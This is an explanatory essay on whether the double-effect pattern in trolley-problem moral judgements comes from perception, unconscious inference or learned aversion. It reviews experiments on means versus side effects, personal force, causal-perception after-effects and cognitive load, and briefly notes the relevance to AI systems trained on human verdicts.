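# Whether moral judgement biases are perceptual or inferential, and what this means for designing ethical AI

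## What does it mean for a bias in moral judgement to be perceptual or inferential?

People do not judge harms by their consequences alone, as two standard stories about a runaway trolley illustrate. In Switch, the trolley is heading for five people trapped on the track, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, the bystander can save the five only by pushing one person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet many people think that turning the switch is permissible and that pushing is wrong. The philosopher Philippa Foot devised the original trolley case in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed the pair in its familiar form.

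Why the verdicts differ is an open question. People may see a push differently from a trolley changing tracks. They may infer, mostly without noticing, that the plan uses the man on the bridge but not the man on the side track. Or they may feel bad about pushing people because they got into trouble for it as children.

A principle that fits the verdicts is much older than trolleys. According to the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas on self-defence, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end, even though it would be impermissible to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version with four conditions:

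- the act itself is good or at least morally indifferent;
- the agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one;
- the bad effect is not what brings the good effect about;
- the good effect is weighty enough to justify allowing the bad one.

On the usual reading, the doctrine of double effect permits diverting the trolley in Switch but forbids pushing the man in Footbridge, because what happens to him is the means of saving the five. The standard example outside trolley cases is a pair of bomber pilots who kill the same number of civilians, one to break the enemy's morale and the other as a side effect of destroying a military target.

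Cushman (2014), in *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, offers a quick test for telling means from side effects, which is whether the agent's plan would still work if the victim weren't there. Diverting the trolley would work even better with nobody on the side track, but the footbridge plan would be impossible with nobody on the footbridge. Some philosophers treat the doctrine as an absolute line, whereas it has a modest effect on ordinary people's ratings. The two trolley cases also differ in that only the footbridge case involves pushing someone.

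The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* defines a cognitive bias as a systematic defect in thinking, but "bias" can also be used neutrally to mean a systematic tendency in judgement, whether or not it is a mistake. The neutral sense suits this case better, because philosophers still disagree about whether the tendency to condemn harm as a means is a defect.

### Perception, inference, and reactions that are neither

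Perception is fast, stimulus-driven processing that produces an appearance and is largely unaffected by the perceiver's beliefs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has just measured them.

This working definition is contested. It draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that perception is fast, automatic and sealed off from information elsewhere in the mind. Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, agrees that there is a real border but bases it on the format of the representations, arguing that perception is picture-like by nature and thought is not. He also accepts that thinking affects seeing a good deal. Nes, Sundberg and Watzl (2021), in *The perception/cognition distinction*, review four ways of drawing the line: how the states feel, how they represent things, where they sit in the mind's flow of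 information, and how closely they depend on what is in front of the perceiver. They leave open whether there is one principled distinction, several or none. There are still clear cases, such as seeing a nearby tree (perception) and thinking about dinner (thought).

Inference is a transition from some representations to another that depends on their content and on background information, whether or not the person is aware of making it. In Cushman's example, a man standing at a soda machine reaches for his back pocket, and an onlooker concludes that he is getting out money and is probably thirsty. Cushman holds that the onlooker can only infer the thirst and the plan, not perceive them. If the onlooker also had the background information that a phone had just rung in that pocket, the same movement would support a different conclusion.

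The clause about awareness is there because most of the inferences at issue are unconscious. A baseball fielder can run to where a fly ball will land without being able to state the mathematics of its path. English speakers say "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" but never "Frank is more foolish than Joe's", though few could state the rule. In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) use these examples to distinguish "operative" knowledge, which guides what people do, from "expressed" knowledge, which they can put into words. They suggest that knowledge of moral principles is often operative.

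In *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, Cushman and Young (2011) draw a similar contrast between a "distinction", which is any factor that affects moral judgement by any route, and a "principle", which is an explicit rule from which a person deliberately reasons. For most people, double effect seems to be a distinction. Cushman notes that when people whose verdicts fit the doctrine have to explain them, only a small proportion come up with anything resembling it. This is good evidence against conscious reasoning from the doctrine, but it is not evidence against unconscious inference or for perception.

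Speed also doesn't show that a judgement is perceptual. Nes and colleagues grant that skilled observers can spot emotions, intentions and perhaps even moral properties quickly and effortlessly, but ask whether they "genuinely perceive, or merely swiftly cognize" them. Block can recognise a pipe wrench by sight, but he thinks he does so by seeing a shape and making a very quick judgement, not by seeing it as a pipe wrench. "Fast" and "intuitive" describe how a judgement arrives and how little effort it takes, and an unconscious inference can arrive as quickly as a perception.

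Not all philosophers accept that perception and inference exclude each other. Susanna Siegel argues that perceptual experiences can be rational or irrational, depending on how they came about. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Rationality of Perception* explains that this claim does not require conscious deliberation. If she is right, an experience could be the conclusion of an inference. A useful comparison of the two hypotheses therefore has to be about whether the process responds mainly to the stimulus or also to what the person believes about the situation.

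A learned reaction can be neither perceptual nor inferential. Suppose a person's past acts of pushing mostly ended in tears or punishment, and the idea of pushing someone now feels bad to them. They are reacting to pushing as a type of action. The reaction is not an inference about a particular push, because it does not come from working out what that push would achieve, and it is not a perception of one, because it can arise with no push in view.

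Much discussion of quick and slow moral judgement draws on dual-process theory. In the minimal version given in the course notes *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, two or more distinct processes produce moral judgements, partly different conditions affect them, and one demands less attention and working memory than another. In Joshua Greene's well-known version, described in *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010), people consciously apply explicit principles in a controlled process, while an automatic process generates emotional responses that conscious reflection cannot access. On this view, weighing costs and benefits favours saving the five in both trolley cases, but only the push triggers an automatic negative response, so the processes conflict only in Footbridge. The theory concerns how many processes there are and how they differ in effort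 and control, so the automatic response to the push could still be a perception, an unconscious inference or a learned aversion.

### Footbridge in four stages

Where a bias could enter depends on how the mind gets from an event to a moral judgement. Hauser and colleagues compare four accounts of this process. In the tradition of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, a person perceives the event, reasons about it consciously and reaches a judgement. For Jonathan Haidt, an emotional response produces the judgement and reasoning comes afterwards as justification. In a hybrid account, both emotion and reasoning contribute to the judgement. Hauser and colleagues' own account adds a step before emotion or reasoning, in which the mind unconsciously analyses who did what to whom, with what intention and what consequences.

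The strong form of their claim, that this analysis produces the verdict unaided and that emotion and reasoning only follow, is controversial. The weak form, that every account needs some such analysis, is hard to dispute. "A mother gratuitously hits her three-year-old" and "a three-year-old gratuitously hits his mother" contain the same people and the same act, but people react to them differently. They have to register who is hitting whom before they can be upset about it.

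The route then has four stages, and Footbridge passes through them like this:

1. The input. For a witness this is the scene itself. For a participant in an experiment it is usually a paragraph of text.
2. The action representation, which is the mind's description of the event in terms of agent, victim, causes, goals, means and side effects, before any moral evaluation. The agent pushes a man, the man lands on the track, his body stops the trolley, and five people live. Their survival is the goal and the earlier links are means to it. In Switch the chain runs from the switch to the trolley to the five, and the death of the one is a branch off to the side, on which nothing the agent wants depends.
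3. The moral evaluation, which takes that description and yields a sense that the push is wrong, or at least worse than the switch. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, proposes that people apply tacit rules at this point, among them a prohibition on intentional battery and the principle of double effect itself. An emotional response or a learned aversion could do the job instead.
4. The reported verdict: a yes or no, or a number on a scale. What people report is not a pure reading of what they felt. Cushman describes a study in which the order of the cases shifted verdicts, and professional philosophers were no more immune than anyone else.

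The second stage is difficult because it is unclear whether the agent in Footbridge intends the man's death or only that his body should block the trolley. If he somehow survived, the plan would still have worked. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear solution to it. Cushman's test avoids the problem by removing the whole victim and not just the death. In effect, it detects whether the agent is using the person. This is close to the philosopher Warren Quinn's revision of the doctrine, which distinguishes harming people by deliberately involving them in one's purpose from harming them without any such involvement. The problem matters to psychology too, because anyone who claims that the mind marks harm as a "means" must explain what exactly it marks.

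Moral judgement may also influence the earlier stage, in which people represent the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Readers may well feel that this agent intended the workman's death but deny that the agent in Switch intended a death, although the two cases have the same causal structure. Joshua Knobe's experiments on the side-effect effect also suggest such an influence, since people called a foreseen side effect intentional more often when it was bad than when it was good. If people sometimes first decide that an act is wrong and then describe it to fit, the action representation is not always the neutral starting point that it is in the scheme.

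The claim that a bias is inferential covers at least two hypotheses, which Cushman and Young call the derived model and the basic model. In the derived model, the bias arises at the second stage, where people represent harm done as a means as more intentional than harm done as a side effect. They would make the same distinction for harmless events, and the moral difference follows from a general readiness to condemn intentional harm. In the basic model, the moral evaluation itself operates on the categories "means" and "side effect", as it would under Mikhail's tacit rule.

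### What "perceptual" could mean

"The bias is perceptual" is more slippery still, and can mean three quite different things.

Perception might supply a skewed action representation. Suppose one group watches in person as someone forces another person over a railing, while a second group watches a trolley change tracks. If people get a stronger visual impression of one person causing harm to another in the push case, even an unbiased moral evaluation will produce a harsher verdict there. Block lends this some support by arguing that people visually attribute causation, as they do faces and number, rather than merely judging that it is present. The account is weaker when it moves from causes to means, because whether a harm is a means depends on the agent's plan, which Cushman thinks people have to infer. A defender must hold either that people can see intentions, which Nes and colleagues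 list among the disputed candidates for perception, or that vision picks up something that usually accompanies harm as a means, such as bodily contact.

People might also perceive the wrongness itself. On this view, a witness sees that the push is wrong in something like the way he sees that the trolley is moving, so the third stage is not a separate step. Some philosophers defend views like this. The claim is much stronger than the one about causes, and evidence that people see who caused what does not support it.

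Calling a bias "perceptual" may also be only a comparison. Haidt holds that moral judgements arise suddenly and without reflection. He gave people stories, including one about a brother and sister who commit incest while taking every precaution against pregnancy. Participants condemned the pair, cited harms that the story had ruled out, and kept to their verdict when someone pointed this out. Their persistence resembles that of the Müller-Lyer illusion. But people would be just as persistent if they were following a rule they could not articulate, or if the idea of incest set off a learned disgust. Moral judgement can be quick and compelling, as perception is, even if perception plays no part in producing it.

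A difficulty with the evidence throughout this subject is that the usual experiment on double effect gives people a written story, so they don't see any event. In one of Cushman and Young's cases, a driver is rushing five sick people to hospital with a cord hanging out of his car, and the cord will knock a rock climber off the roadside unless the driver slows down. Participants read an explicit statement of what would happen if he slowed down and what would happen if he did not.

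So tracing such verdicts to skewed perception requires a further claim. Perhaps reading the story calls up mental images that engage the visual system, or habits formed by watching real events carry over to descriptions of them. Either could be true, but each needs its own evidence. A bias that appears in readers shows that people can have it without seeing the harm, though vision might still add to it when they see the event.

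The origin of the bias matters to AI designers because it affects whether a system trained on human text, images or ratings will acquire the same tendency. Much like the participants in these experiments, a system trained only on text has no event to see, but it has many human verdicts to learn from.

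## How strong is the double-effect pattern, and which features of a case produce it?

The double-effect pattern looks very strong in the two standard trolley cases. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) put trolley cases to about 5,000 website visitors from 120 countries, though mostly from English-speaking ones. When only the first case each person saw is counted, 89% thought it permissible to turn the train in a version of Switch, and 11% thought it permissible to shove the man in Footbridge. The gap appeared in all 36 subgroups large enough to test, which were defined by nationality, religion, age, schooling or sex.

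The double-effect pattern looks smaller on rating scales. On a scale from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely wrong), Cushman puts the average for Switch at about 4 and the average for the push at about 5. When the other differences between the cases are removed, harming someone as a means rather than as a side effect raises the rating by only about 0.3 of a point. If people applied the doctrine of double effect the way philosophers state it, they would rate Switch like a harmless activity and the push like murder.

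These figures come from *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), in which Cushman, Young and Hauser had 332 people rate 30 test cases online on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). A 4 for Switch therefore means "permissible", which is also the doctrine's verdict, although it is the midpoint of the scale. The push is rated about a point lower, toward forbidden. A yes/no question turns every rating just below permissible into a no, which is probably part of why the contrast looks so much bigger in the web study.

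The 0.3 figure is also approximate. In the six pairs of cases that tested the means/side-effect distinction, the difference ranged from 0.24 to 1.12 points, with a median of about 0.3. One unusually strong pair pulls the mean up to 0.46.

### What else differs between the switch and the push

Switch and Footbridge differ in several ways besides the role of the victim's death, so comparing them can't show which feature people respond to. The most obvious difference is physical contact. To separate it from the rest, Cushman and colleagues built minimal pairs, meaning pairs of cases that differ in one feature only. Three of their cases involve a runaway boxcar and five people in its path:

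- Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track, and the lever also happens to drop a man in front of it there.
- Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the boxcar's path, so that his body slows it down.
- Frank pushes the man off the footbridge by hand.

Participants rated Evan's action 0.50 points less permissible than Dennis's, and Frank's 1.07 points less permissible than Evan's. So about two thirds of the drop from Dennis to Frank comes from replacing a lever with a push, while the victim serves as a means in both cases. Most of the other contact pairs gave smaller differences, and one, at 0.10, was the only difference among the study's 18 pairs that was not statistically significant.

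The relevant feature of the push may be personal force rather than contact, as Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) proposed in *Pushing Moral Buttons*. Personal force is present when the agent's own muscles generate the force that hits the victim. Pushing someone with a pole involves personal force without contact. Shooting someone does not involve personal force, because an explosion supplies the force, and neither does dropping someone through a trapdoor, because gravity supplies it.

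In one experiment, 468 people approached in public places in New York and Boston each judged one of four versions of the footbridge case. The agent either pushed the man with his hands, pushed him with a pole, opened a trapdoor with a switch right beside him, or opened it with a switch some way off. Ratings were similar for hands and pole, and for the near and far switches, so physical contact and closeness made no detectable difference here. Force did make a difference, as pushing with the pole was rated significantly worse than using the near switch, by 0.40 standard deviations.

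A follow-up with 91 people used a scenario in which a speedboat was too heavy to reach five drowning swimmers in time. On a scale from forbidden to obligatory, pushing a passenger overboard averaged 2.28 by hand and 2.33 with an oar, while accelerating so that he fell off the back averaged 3.30. The samples are small, but it's reassuring that the results agree across two quite different stories and two different scales.

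Two other rival explanations concern causes. The first, from Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron, is that people object to directly caused harm. A push acts on the victim's body, whereas a switch acts on the trolley, which then changes course and hits someone. Cushman points out that this distinction depends on how one counts the steps. Physics doesn't determine whether falling off a bridge and being hit by a trolley are one step or two.

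Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich looked instead at where the agent intervenes. In Footbridge he acts on the victim, moving a man who was in no danger into the path of the trolley. In Switch he acts on the threat, and the victim stays where he was. Cushman reports that this feature affects judgements even when experimenters vary it independently of whether the harm is a means or a side effect. The usual pair of trolley cases varies both at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the influence of double effect.

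Some readers may also not believe the story. Stopping a trolley with a person sounds unlikely to work, and someone who doubts it has an ordinary reason to condemn the push. Greene and colleagues asked participants what they thought would happen in real life, and those who expected worse results than the story promised rated the action as less acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that these participants may have been rationalising a verdict they had already reached. The effect of personal force remained after they controlled statistically for these expectations.

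### The passenger on the boat

Cushman gives a pair of cases without the causal and physical differences, also set on a boat. Five people are drowning in the distance. The pilot can save them by accelerating hard, but this will throw his one passenger off the back to drown. In the side-effect version, the pilot needs the speed to get there in time, and the passenger's fall merely results from it. In the means version, the passenger's weight is slowing the boat down, so the rescue depends on the passenger going overboard.

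The pilot accelerates in both versions and never touches the passenger, who comes off the boat in the same way. Participants in the 2006 study still rated the means version 0.29 points less permissible. In a companion pair of cases that varied physical contact, the difference was 0.89 points, about three times as large.

The average difference was 0.29, but it varied widely between participants (standard deviation 1.15), and many probably drew no distinction between the two versions.

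This pair is also a problem for Cushman's test of imagining the victim away. The test gives the wrong answer for the boat, because without the passenger the boat would be light enough to reach the swimmers and nobody would be harmed. The pilot needs the passenger off the boat, whereas the man on the footbridge is needed on the track. It would be better to ask whether the plan would still work if the harmful event didn't happen. If the passenger clung on, the rescue would still succeed in the side-effect version but fail in the means version.

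"Harm as a means" covers both using a person and getting a person out of the way. Experiments often don't distinguish the two, though people may not object to them equally.

### A trolley pair that doesn't always work

Trolley researchers also have a controlled pair of cases, but its results are less consistent. In the web study, Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch that sends a train onto a side track, where an obstacle will slow it down and give five men time to escape. Ned's train would be slowed by a heavy man, and Oscar's by a heavy object with a man standing in front of it. Hauser and colleagues found that 56% of people would permit Ned to throw the switch and 72% would permit Oscar to do so.

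That is a gap of 16 percentage points, compared with 78 for the standard pair, and the wording may explain part of it. Participants read that "the heavy object is a man", a chilling description of a person, and Oscar's story had no equivalent phrase. Waldmann and Dieterich suspected that this wording caused the gap, and Greene and colleagues came to agree after finding no significant difference in a similar pair of their own.

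Results from other studies also conflict. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) lists four studies, including the web study, that asked for a yes or no on cases of this type. Of the other three, John Mikhail's found 48% approval for harm as a means and 62% for harm as a side effect. Aaron Zimmerman's found 89% approval whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and May's found 77% for both.

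Feltz and May pooled 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants and sorted them by whether the means case involved personal contact that the side-effect case lacked. The figures below are in standard deviations, so a figure of 1 would mean that the average ratings of the two cases differ by one standard deviation.

| Design | Contact in the means case only | No such contact |
|---|---|---|
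| Different people rated each case | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| The same people rated both cases | 0.71 | 0.24 |

The right-hand column gives the closest available thing to a general estimate of the effect of the means/side-effect distinction alone. The estimate is above zero in both rows, but the 95% confidence intervals come close to zero, running from 0.02 to 0.80 in the upper row and from 0.05 to 0.42 in the lower. Results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain. Feltz and May found no sign that researchers had left null results unpublished. They think the failures to replicate mostly come from studies too small to detect an effect of this size, which seems plausible for an effect of 0.24.

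In the left-hand column's studies, contact was present in one case and absent in the other, so the 0.99 includes any effect of contact by itself. It doesn't show that contact makes people more sensitive to the difference between means and side effects, because the two influences might just add up.

### Force and means together

Testing for more than addition requires all four combinations, with and without force, as a means and as a side effect. Greene and colleagues got these by going back to the 2006 data and re-sorting the 19 cases in which the agent acts. The averages, again from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), were:

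| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |
| Harm as a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |

Force lowered ratings only when the harm was a means. When the harm was a side effect (top row), ratings rose slightly with force, but the rise was not significant. The gap between side effect and means was 0.67 without force and 1.61 with it, whereas it would have been the same if the effects of force and means simply added up.

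This is suggestive, but the four cells use different stories rather than minimal pairs, and one cell has only three stories. The interaction was significant at p = .04. The reanalysis also cannot count as independent support for the 2006 study, since it uses the same answers.

Greene and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which 366 people each judged one case. Two of the cases resembled Ned's and Oscar's. In the other two, Joe has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and a man is standing in the way. In one, Joe knocks the man off as a side effect of running past him. In the other, Joe has to push him aside to get through. The man falls to his death in both.

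Participants rated the deliberate push as less acceptable than each of the other three cases, which did not differ significantly from one another. Surprisingly, they rated the collision about as acceptable as throwing a switch, even though it involves bodily contact, direct harm and a new danger to a man who had been safe. This suggests that none of those features makes an action much less acceptable when the harm is a side effect.

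There are two reasons for caution. The man on the narrow footbridge is an obstacle, like the passenger on the boat, and Joe doesn't use him for anything. Greene and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest it may be why participants rated the deliberate push fairly mildly, close to the trapdoor cases. So the experiment may have tested shoving people aside more than using them. It also found no effect of using someone as a means without force, whereas the reanalysis found one (the 0.67). The boat pair and the meta-analysis favour a small effect over none.

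Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, studied these questions in Eastern, Southern and Western countries. They found the effect of personal force in every cultural cluster, which suggests that a dislike of harm by muscular force is not limited to the West. They describe the evidence for the interaction in the Eastern and Southern clusters as inconclusive, and the result depended on which participants they excluded. They also found no strong association between people's verdicts and how individualist or collectivist those people were.

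### People can't say why

In the final stage of the 2006 study, participants whose ratings fitted one of the principles under test saw the two cases again, side by side, and had to explain why they had judged one case more permissible than the other. The coders counted an explanation as sufficient if it mentioned any factual difference between the cases that could account for the ratings, even if it wasn't the difference the researchers had in mind.

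Explanations were sufficient 81% of the time when the cases contrasted action with omission, 60% when the contrast was contact, and 32% when it was means and side effects. These are shares of 526 explanations, not of people, since one participant could explain up to five pairs. When explaining the means/side-effect pairs, people said in 22% of their answers that they were unsure how to justify their judgements, and in 17% they denied any moral difference between cases they had just rated differently. Others claimed to have clicked the wrong button, or brought in facts that weren't in the story.

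People could often name physical contact as the reason for their judgement, but some then disowned it. One participant wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive". This participant seems to have worked out the principle only after judging the cases, and to have thought little of it. Most people never identified the distinction between means and side effects, so they could not reject it in the same way.

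When Hauser and colleagues had the same people judge Ned's and Oscar's cases in one sitting, only 5.8% gave different verdicts, presumably because the stories look so alike that people repeat their first answer. To find more people who judged the cases differently and ask them why, the researchers wrote to people who had seen just one case and sent them the other, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 judged Oscar's action permissible but not Ned's. The researchers set aside explanations that were blank or relied on invented facts. That left 23 people, 20 of whom failed to identify any factual difference between the cases.

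The sample of 23 is small, and the researchers had to discard almost twice as many as they kept. But the standard pair gave a similar result in a much larger group, where 70% of 330 usable explanations were insufficient, even though the push is an obvious difference between the two cases. Exposure to moral philosophy raised the share of sufficient explanations only from 27% to 41%.

As Cushman and colleagues note, the method can rule out conscious reasoning more reliably than it can confirm it. Someone who cites the difference between acting and not acting may have reasoned from it, or may have noticed it only when asked to explain their judgement.

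### What a theory has to fit

Any account of where this bias comes from has to explain why the effect is small and graded, why most people can't put it into words, and why it seems to grow when the agent uses personal force. Each of these features rules out some accounts, or at least makes them harder to defend.

A theory on which the mind contains the doctrine of double effect as a strict rule has to explain why the rule moves ratings so little. The averages may hide differences between people. Feltz and May point out that if half the population drew a strong distinction, worth a full standard deviation, and the other half drew none, the pooled effect would be about 0.5. The average would then suggest a moderate distinction that no individual drew. Two findings are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it: ratings in the boat pair were widely scattered, and only a third of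 those who replied to Hauser and colleagues split their verdicts.

The role of personal force can be interpreted in opposite ways. Greene has argued that action, harm as a means and personal force together trigger a single alarm about violence, perhaps because the mind monitors plans for muscular action. The means/side-effect distinction would then matter little on its own. Feltz and May suggest that people may instead care about whether harm is used as a means, and that contact merely helps them notice when it is. They compare contact to having one's eyes open, which greatly affects whether someone judges an object to be red but is not part of the reason for calling it red.

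If an alarm about violence explains the double-effect pattern, it must also explain cases where nobody is violent. DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, wrote matched stories about twelve offences, most of them non-violent. In one pair, a married detective either trades sex for information or has sex to protect her cover while disguised as a stripper. Students rated the trade about 20.5 and the sex under cover about 15.3 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 100. They made similar distinctions for theft, cheating and pollution, though not for cannibalism or taking heroin. When participants had to choose between the two versions, the side-effect pattern appeared for all twelve offences.

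Theft, cheating and accelerating a boat involve no personal force, so an explanation of why people hate pushing doesn't account for the 0.29 in the boat case.

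## Which experiments can tell perception from inference?

The lower rating for the means version of the boat case could come from perception, inference or a learned aversion, so more ratings of the same kind won't decide between them. An experiment can separate perception from inference only if the two would produce different results. Many of the experiments cited in this debate don't meet that condition.

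### After-effects

When people stare at a waterfall for a long time and then look at the rocks beside it, the rocks seem to drift upwards. Vision scientists call this adaptation. Long exposure to a feature makes whatever comes next look less like that feature, which is good evidence that something in the visual system is tuned to it. Some after-effects are also confined to one part of the retina. A coloured afterimage, for example, moves with the eyes and doesn't spread to the rest of the view.

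In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Albert Michotte devised a display that researchers later used to test whether people adapt to causes. A black square slides up to a red one and stops on contact, and the red square immediately moves off at the same speed. *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality*, a registered replication study, stresses that the screen shows only two shapes and their motions. Yet Michotte's observers reported that the black square pushed the red one, an effect researchers call launching. *The effect of perceptual history on the interpretation of causality* contrasts Michotte's view that people directly perceive causation here with David Hume's view that they infer it.

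In *Visual Adaptation of the Perception of Causality*, Rolfs, Dambacher and Cavanagh (2013) had observers watch launches for a long time and then judge further events. The observers now judged more of these events to be non-causal, but only when the events fell on the part of the retina that had received the launches. Cavanagh writes in *The Language of Vision* that launches to the left and right of where people were looking changed what they saw there, but not above or below, and that the affected area moved with their eyes. He argues that if people had adapted an inference, the effect would have spread over the whole visual field.

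This seems right, because someone who had grown tired of calling events collisions would have no reason to stop only when they appeared slightly to the left of where she was looking.

Kominsky and Wenig (2025), in *Causal Perception(s)*, used a version of the method with ambiguous test events. In each event, one disc moves towards another and stops when the two overlap by anything from 0% to 100%, and the other disc then moves off. With no overlap most people see a launch, and with full overlap they see one disc pass over the other. Participants classified 180 of these events while an eye tracker checked their gaze. They then watched 400 clear launches and classified another 180 test events, with 16 more launches before each event. The dot they had to fixate moved across the screen between watching and testing, so the researchers could compare a test event at the same place on the screen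 as the launches with one at the same place on the retina.

After the launches, reports of passing rose by about 7 percentage points more at the matching place on the retina than at the matching place on the screen. Three other groups watched events that each lacked some feature of an ordinary launch. This difference was 10 points when the first disc struck a square between the two discs, 5 points when the second disc shattered, and 6 points when the second disc changed colour without moving. All four figures differed significantly from zero but not from one another, so the after-effect doesn't depend on direct contact or on the second disc's movement.

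The effects are modest, and the participants were selected. To fill four groups of 20, the researchers excluded 30 volunteers who couldn't reliably tell a clear launch from a clear pass at the speed used.

Ohl and Rolfs (2025), in *Visual routines for detecting causal interactions are tuned to motion direction*, asked which features of a launch matter for adaptation. They ran three experiments with eight observers each and measured the overlap at which people were equally likely to report a launch or a pass. Before adaptation this was 60%. After 320 launches in the same direction as the test events it fell to 40%, so an event with 50% overlap, which people had mostly reported as a launch, was now mostly reported as a pass. After launches in the opposite direction it fell only to 55%. Halving or doubling the speed between the launches and the test events made no detectable difference.

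Ohl and Rolfs also made the discs red and green, and the after-effect largely survived when they swapped the colours. It is therefore unlikely that observers had noticed that red discs do the launching and become stricter about red discs, since an after-effect produced that way would not have survived the swap.

As a control, Ohl and Rolfs used "slip" events, in which the first disc passes across the second and stops on the far side before the second moves. The motion is much the same, but people see two independent movements, and the after-effect was far weaker.

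#### What an after-effect leaves open

A missing after-effect is weak evidence that people only infer causation. In entraining, the first disc hits the second and the two travel on together. In *Retinotopic adaptation reveals distinct categories of causal perception*, Kominsky and Scholl (2020) found that adapting people to entraining had no effect on whether they saw launches or passes. But this test used the wrong scale. When Kominsky and Wenig replaced it with events that were ambiguous between a launch and a sustained push, adapting to entraining made people report more launches. Adapting to a single disc in continuous motion did not have this effect.

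Researchers also disagree somewhat about how local the after-effect is. Kominsky and Wenig found a weaker change away from the matching place on the retina, but they acknowledge that this part might be a response bias. A preprint by van Zantwijk, Rolfs and Ohl supports a local effect. *The Spatial Specificity and Recovery from Visual Adaptation in Causality Perception* reports that adaptation disappeared when the test event was three degrees of visual angle away, roughly two fingers' width at arm's length.

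A clear launch elsewhere on the screen can make people see an ambiguous event as a launch too. *Putting causality into context*, another preprint, reports that this influence remained strong after adaptation. Seeing a cause therefore seems to involve more than the adapted local detectors, and the after-effect can't show whether the additional process is perceptual.

A moral version of the experiment is possible in principle. Researchers would need a graded series of film clips running from a deliberate shove to an accidental bump, with ambiguous clips in between that people could see as either. They would first show viewers hundreds of clear shoves on one side of where they are looking. If the ambiguous clips then looked more accidental on that side only, vision would be registering something about shoves. The graded series would be hard to make, since Kominsky and Wenig say they have no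 idea what a suitable ambiguous event would look like even for a shattering disc.

Even if the experiment succeeded, it wouldn't show whether people condemn the shove because of what their visual system detected. Researchers also can't use it with the usual trolley stories, because events described in text don't appear at any particular location on the retina.

### Changing what people believe

Visual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer usually persist after viewers learn that they are illusions. Launching is similar. Nobody believes that shapes on a monitor exert forces, yet Kominsky and Scholl describe the impression of causation as vivid regardless of what viewers believe.

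To use persistence as a test, an experimenter gives people information that should remove a judgement and looks for anything that remains. If an appearance remains, that favours perception. Moral psychologists often check whether the verdict remains, which is the wrong test because in an illusion the verdict does change. A person who has measured the lines will say that they are equal but still look unequal. The moral counterpart would be someone who now thinks the push is no worse than the switch but finds that it still seems worse. Someone who just goes on condemning the push, as Haidt's participants went on condemning incest, hasn't reported an appearance that conflicts with their verdict.

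Even a person who reports that conflict might not be perceiving anything, because learned aversions can also outlast a change of mind. For example, someone can still fear a spider after learning that it is harmless.

The opposite result is more informative. If two groups watch the same event with different background information and judge it differently, the difference came from what they believed. The boat cases suit this design well because one silent film could serve for both versions, with each group hearing a different reason why the pilot has to accelerate.

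A defender of the perceptual view could reply that the background information changed how the film looked. Philosophers call such a direct influence of beliefs or desires on what a person perceives cognitive penetration. Firestone, in *Précis of "Cognition does not affect perception"*, a summary of work done largely with the psychologist Brian Scholl, counts over 175 papers since 1995 that report such influences, and argues that none of them succeeds. If he is wrong, a judgement's sensitivity to belief doesn't rule out perception. But the reply would still concede that the judgement depends on the viewer's understanding of the plan, as the doctrine of double effect requires, whether or not that understanding also changed how the film looked.

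### Brief displays

Experimenters can also flash an image for a fraction of a second, then immediately show a second image, called a mask, which cuts short the visual processing of the first. If people can still tell a shove from a stumble, they did not need a long look or a careful search of the scene. This favours a perceptual explanation, especially if they were unaware of the image. Kominsky and Wenig cite evidence of this kind for launching, which the visual system distinguishes from non-causal events before people become aware of them.

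A mask stops the eye from collecting more information about an image, but the viewer can keep drawing conclusions from what she has already seen until she presses a key. The experimenter therefore needs to limit the response time as well as the display time, though even a quick response may come from a quick inference.

Memory also complicates these experiments. When words are flashed for 40 to 60 milliseconds, people identify morally relevant words such as "illegal" more accurately than words such as "limited", but Firestone argues that this difference arises in recognising the words, which involves memory, rather than in seeing them.

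A brief display can't convey most of a trolley case. A viewer could perhaps tell from a glimpse that one man is pushing another, but not that the pushed man's body will stop a trolley or that five people will otherwise die. Without those facts, she can't tell whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

### Load, time pressure and second answers

Much more of the moral evidence comes from experiments that interfere with thinking. Participants judge dilemmas while doing a second task (cognitive load) or against a deadline, and the experimenter compares their verdicts with those of people who could think freely. Researchers call a verdict "utilitarian" if it favours sacrificing one person to save more, and "deontological" if it opposes the sacrifice on grounds of rights or duties. The reasoning behind these experiments comes from Greene's dual-process theory. If utilitarian verdicts depend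 on controlled thought, load and time pressure should make them rarer.

The results are mixed. In a 2008 experiment by Greene and colleagues, cognitive load slowed utilitarian judgements but not deontological ones. However, *On the Wrong Track* (Kahane, 2012) points out that load did not change how often people made utilitarian judgements, although Greene's theory implied that it should. Greene had also reported that utilitarian answers to cases like Footbridge took longer, but this result did not hold up when the stories were better matched.

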